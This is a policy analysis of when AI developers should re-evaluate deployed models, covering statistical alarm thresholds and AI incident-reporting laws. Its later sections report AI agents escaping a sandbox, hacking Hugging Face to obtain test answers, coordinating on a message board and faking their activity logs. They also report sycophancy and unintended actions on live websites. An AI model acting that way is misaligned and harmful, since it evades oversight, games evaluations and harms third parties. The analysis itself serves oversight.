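The Datalink, a vaccine surveillance system, showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections. Officials changed their advice after further analysis confirmed this. For the meningitis vaccine Menactra, voluntary reports suggested a link with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the Datalink showed no increase, and vaccination continued.

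Some alarms come from changes in how data are recorded. When Davis and colleagues tested the system on old records, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, contrary to earlier studies. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, and the result reversed once the investigators adjusted for that trend. An AI developer who installs a better grader should therefore recalculate the predicted count before restarting the alarm.

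Early alarms can also fade. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff at the vaccine maker Pfizer, reports that early surveillance of the shingles vaccine Shingrix showed a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a signal that did not last. Of the 18 vaccine studies reviewed, 15 set an alarm threshold in advance, but only six followed up with a more rigorous evaluation.

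Late reports are another difficulty. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential methods generally assume the data used in an earlier test will not change later. A failure that occurred in March but reaches the developer in May breaks this assumption. Gandhi and colleagues report that some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for records to fill in. Researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic couldn't wait, so they modelled the delay. An AI developer should probably also model the delay when a failure is dangerous.

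### Twenty alarms at once

A developer tracks many kinds of failure, and the alarm for any of them can be false. If 20 alarms are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Running all 20 checks every month would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate that many and find nothing may well ignore the next alarm.

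The standard correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm among all the alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 20 alarms, it allows each one a 0.25% chance. With two failures expected and a CV of 1, this raises the threshold from eight failures to 15. A model that fails five times as often as predicted would then set off its alarm only 8% of the time, instead of 78%.

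Williams and colleagues divided a similar error budget when they searched for new types of misbehaviour, although theirs limited missed problems instead of false alarms. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any common new type, assumed there would be at most ten types, and so allowed 0.5% for each. Their detection limit of about 3 per 100,000 depends on that division.

A developer could divide the budget unequally, giving half to the two or three most dangerous categories and splitting the rest among the others, so that the alarms for serious harm stay sensitive.

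An alarm can also trigger a smaller response than repeating the evaluation. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly tests for 15 health outcomes as a rapid screening method with limited control for other explanations. An AI developer can likewise respond to an alarm at the 5% threshold by reading the failures and looking for a shared cause. If reading eight conversations takes an afternoon, 12 false alarms a year are tolerable. The stricter threshold then applies only to the expensive step of repeating the evaluation.

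### Setting the threshold by cost

There is nothing special about 5%. It takes no account of what a missed problem would cost or what a needless retest would cost, and a trigger should depend on both. Let *p* be the chance that the test was invalid, *d* the chance that a new evaluation would reveal the fault, *H* the harm that the fault would otherwise do before the next scheduled evaluation, and *C* the cost of the new evaluation, including any delay. The developer should retest when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost:

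*pdH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*dH*).

In the earlier example, the model fails once per million uses if the test was valid and 100 times per million if it was invalid. If people use the model another million times before its next scheduled evaluation, an invalid test would mean 99 extra failures. A retest in this example costs $100,000 and has an 80% chance of finding the fault in time to prevent them.

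| Harm per failure | Harm the retest should avoid, if the test was invalid | Retest when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $79,000 | Never |
| $10,000 | $790,000 | 13% |
| $100,000 | $7.9 million | 1.3% |
| $10 million | $790 million | 0.013% |

One failure in 10,000 uses raises *p* to 66%, which justifies a retest in every row except the top one. If each failure costs $100,000, a retest is still justified after 10,000 uses without a failure, because *p* remains 1.9%. If each failure costs $10 million, one failure in 100,000 uses justifies a retest, although that record mostly supports the test.

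Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments accept many false alarms so as to miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. These institutions require different amounts of evidence because their mistakes have different consequences.

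Nobody can estimate *p* to within a hundredth of a percent. The 0.03% for one failure in 100,000 uses depends heavily on assuming two exact rates, and a slightly different model could make it many times larger. This is a reason to let any confirmed case of the worst failures reopen the evaluation, rather than calculate a fine threshold for them. Srivastava proposes such a rule as an untested default. Under it, a completed harm on a claim tied to severe or irreversible consequences stops the system until a review, while repeated near misses require the developer to fix the fault and retest before extending the system's use.

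Price considers the objection that a large enough imagined disaster would then prohibit almost everything, and replies that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. That reply depends on who counts as an expert, and other experts dismiss the concern. The objection has much less force against retesting, because a retest has a limited cost and its result changes *p*. If the evaluator starts with a *p* of 5% and each new test would reveal 80% of the remaining faults, one pass lowers *p* to about 1%, and four passes lower it to 0.008%. After four passes, the rule would not require another test even if each failure cost $10 million.

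The calculation requires each new test to have different weaknesses from the last. Rerunning the original test with more prompts would leave *p* almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues similarly say that a second argument reduces the doubt left by the first if the two are independent.

A developer can also reduce *C* by choosing a milder first response. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lower speeds, through keeping cars out of certain areas, to grounding the fleet in an extreme case. An AI developer could withdraw one tool, or require human approval for one kind of action, while the new tests run. If the restriction costs $10,000 and prevents the same share of the harm, the threshold for failures that cost $10,000 each falls from 13% to 1.3%, low enough that the restriction would stay in place after 10,000 clean uses.

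## What laws and companies treat as grounds for reassessment

European and American rules for frontier models would probably not require a developer to do anything if its model produced five, or even 500, false reports in 10,000 turns. The main triggers in these rules are serious harm, a new or changed model, and the passing of time. When triggered, most of the rules require a report, not a new evaluation.

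| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incident | Report it, with the root cause and corrective action |
| | New model, significant update, or evidence that undermines the earlier assessment | Carry out a full risk assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days |
| | New or substantially modified model | Publish a report that summarises any risk assessments |
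| | Three months; one year | Summarise assessments of internal use; review the safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Company frameworks | Capability close to a set threshold | Evaluate the model and strengthen safeguards |

### The European rules

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, and track and report serious incidents. Under *Recital 115*, the duty to report covers incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems. Providers can show that they comply by following an optional Code of Practice. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026,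 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A company that signs the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases.

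Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories carry out the full risk process before releasing a model and before a significant update. The Code also calls for reassessment when something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, or a reason to doubt that the evaluations apply outside the test. Of these rules, this is the closest to a statistical trigger, because it can reopen an assessment before anyone gets hurt. But it sets no numerical threshold, so the developer initially decides what counts as "materially".

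### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's frontier AI law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
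- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If nobody was hurt, someone could steal a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident. This was deliberate, since an analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

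The incident report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The law doesn't require the developer to say how many similar incidents it has seen, or how much the model was used over the period in which they occurred. California must publish combined figures every year from January 2027, but nobody will be able to calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how much the models were used.

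The law requires a public report for each new or substantially modified model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The developer's own framework defines "substantially modified", and the law doesn't prescribe a test, so the duty to re-evaluate a changed model is only as strict as that framework makes it. The yearly review covers the framework and doesn't require developers to repeat a model's evaluation.

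New York's RAISE Act copies the four categories (New York State Senate, 2026). The main difference is how quickly developers must report a critical incident. California gives them 15 days from discovering it, whereas New York gives them 72 hours, which can begin once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that fines start at $1 million and reach $3 million for later violations. New York's regulator, unlike California's, also has broad power to make rules and might use it to ask for exposure, though the federal government may challenge both laws first.

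### What companies promise to do

The companies' own frameworks base reassessment mostly on a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and committed the developer to testing whether its models were approaching them.

The frameworks differ in what prompts new tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed to test after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covered deployment changes that made an earlier assessment inapplicable. The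 companies have revised these documents repeatedly, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again in 2026.

A capability trigger can prompt reassessment before any harm occurs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra after the model reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. But a capability trigger doesn't depend on how often a model fails. If the rate of false reports rose tenfold in use while the model's abilities stayed the same, the model would be no closer to any of these thresholds.

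SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about whether the framework's wording was clear. Fortune reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation upheld the claim. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed.

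### A break-in below the threshold

An incident in July 2026 exposed the gap in the state laws. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

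Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board other agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in on its own, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did so on 21 July.

A California emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, which ruled out the three categories that depend on harm. Arnold and Llerena go through the conditions of the fourth:

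| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguably. The agents got round their restrictions, but may simply have used every available means |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguably. The test was meant to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The damage was small and far from mass harm |

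Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the first condition easier to meet, but the third is still the obstacle. It is an odd condition to put on a first report, because it often takes an investigation to find out whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore need the results of an inquiry to know whether it must notify anyone who could demand one.

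The outside investigation had limits too. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company responded. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes, but the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either.

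### Decisions that changed after use

Three decisions show what developers do when the evidence from use is hard to ignore. The first is OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users noticed the problem within days. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

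Anthropic took much longer to find that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company reported the false tip to the Philadelphia police after two months, and found one of the break-ins after about seven months. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger, but tests without the live internet may resemble real use less closely. If so, the gap between test results and results in real use will widen for behaviour that depends on the web, and Anthropic should give the forecasts from those tests less weight.

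The escape at OpenAI was the most serious of the three. The cyberattack test depended on the sandbox holding, and the first irregular activity appeared about two months before the company disclosed the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes OpenAI's rewritten safety rules to the breakout, which had gone on for months before the attack on Hugging Face.

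None of these decisions depended on a failure rate. That was reasonable for the sandbox, since one escape disproves the claim that agents can't escape. It was less satisfactory for sycophancy, which is a matter of degree. An update that made the model slightly more sycophantic might have caused few complaints and stayed in use, although a grader run on ordinary conversations could have measured the change.

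No legal requirement prompted any of the decisions either. SB 53 was not yet law in April 2025, and Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI disclosed its own. The public learned of these cases because users complained, a victim spoke up or a company chose to publish.

### The case for a fixed threshold

The advantages of a harm threshold are that outsiders can often verify a death or a billion-dollar loss, and that a company can know what it must report without first agreeing on a statistical model. California's emergency services office defends the narrow rule by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An office might well miss an important report if it received thousands of trivial ones.

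Vague terms can also stop a reporting scheme from working. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework for AI, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed the law, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

A statistical trigger is easier to manipulate, because the developer supplies most of the inputs. In the opening case, an alarm that allows for a CV of 1 goes off at eight failures. The developer could raise that threshold to 11 by declaring a CV of 2, which would look like admitting that its tests are uncertain. It could also choose a less sensitive grader or define the failure more narrowly.

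### What a harm threshold misses

The main objection to a harm threshold is that it discards the most informative evidence. Suppose one escape in 1,000 injures somebody. A regulator who hears only about injuries would have a 90% chance of hearing nothing after 100 escapes, so the lack of reports would be almost no evidence of whether there had been 100 escapes or none. This defeats the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The report also says that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

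Thresholds can also give a company a reason not to look for problems. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report and longer to report them. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessments find, and the assessments don't have to meet a minimum standard, it benefits from assessing less. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reporting less burdensome and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also object to defining the regulated models by training compute, because an agent's risk depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people deploy it.

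GovAI, a research organisation, proposes seven changes to these reporting schemes:

1. Include near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of the serious ones.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
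7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face break-in within the rules. They need a workable definition of a near miss, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a simple one, an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Taken literally, that covers an enormous number of events. Arnold and Llerena would match the scope of reporting to its burden, with brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones on a few. They would also let companies report periodically, and combine and anonymise some reports.

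Legal protection for candid reports is harder to judge, because it should reduce companies' incentive to avoid looking for problems but could also shield a company that had ignored warnings for months. Limiting the protection to incidents that the company found and reported promptly would keep most of the benefit.

GovAI's list doesn't include exposure, meaning the number of tasks the model has performed, although a rule on preserved data would be the natural place for it. A developer who already has to preserve logs of failures could also preserve a count of tasks with little extra effort.

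A law could also set the procedure for choosing a threshold without setting the threshold itself. Before release, the developer would register its forecast for each kind of failure, the exposure it will log and the number of failures that would reopen the evaluation. The regulator could calculate the CV from the developer's past forecasts, which would remove the easiest way to manipulate the threshold. A short list of severe events would still require a report after a single case. In California, a large developer could write such a trigger into its framework today, and SB 53 would then require it to comply. Few companies are likely to volunteer, because they would be more likely to breach a precise commitment than a vague one.

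The state's own requirements therefore matter more. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include state baseline standards, wider incident reporting, and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement doesn't say whether incident reports would have to include exposure.
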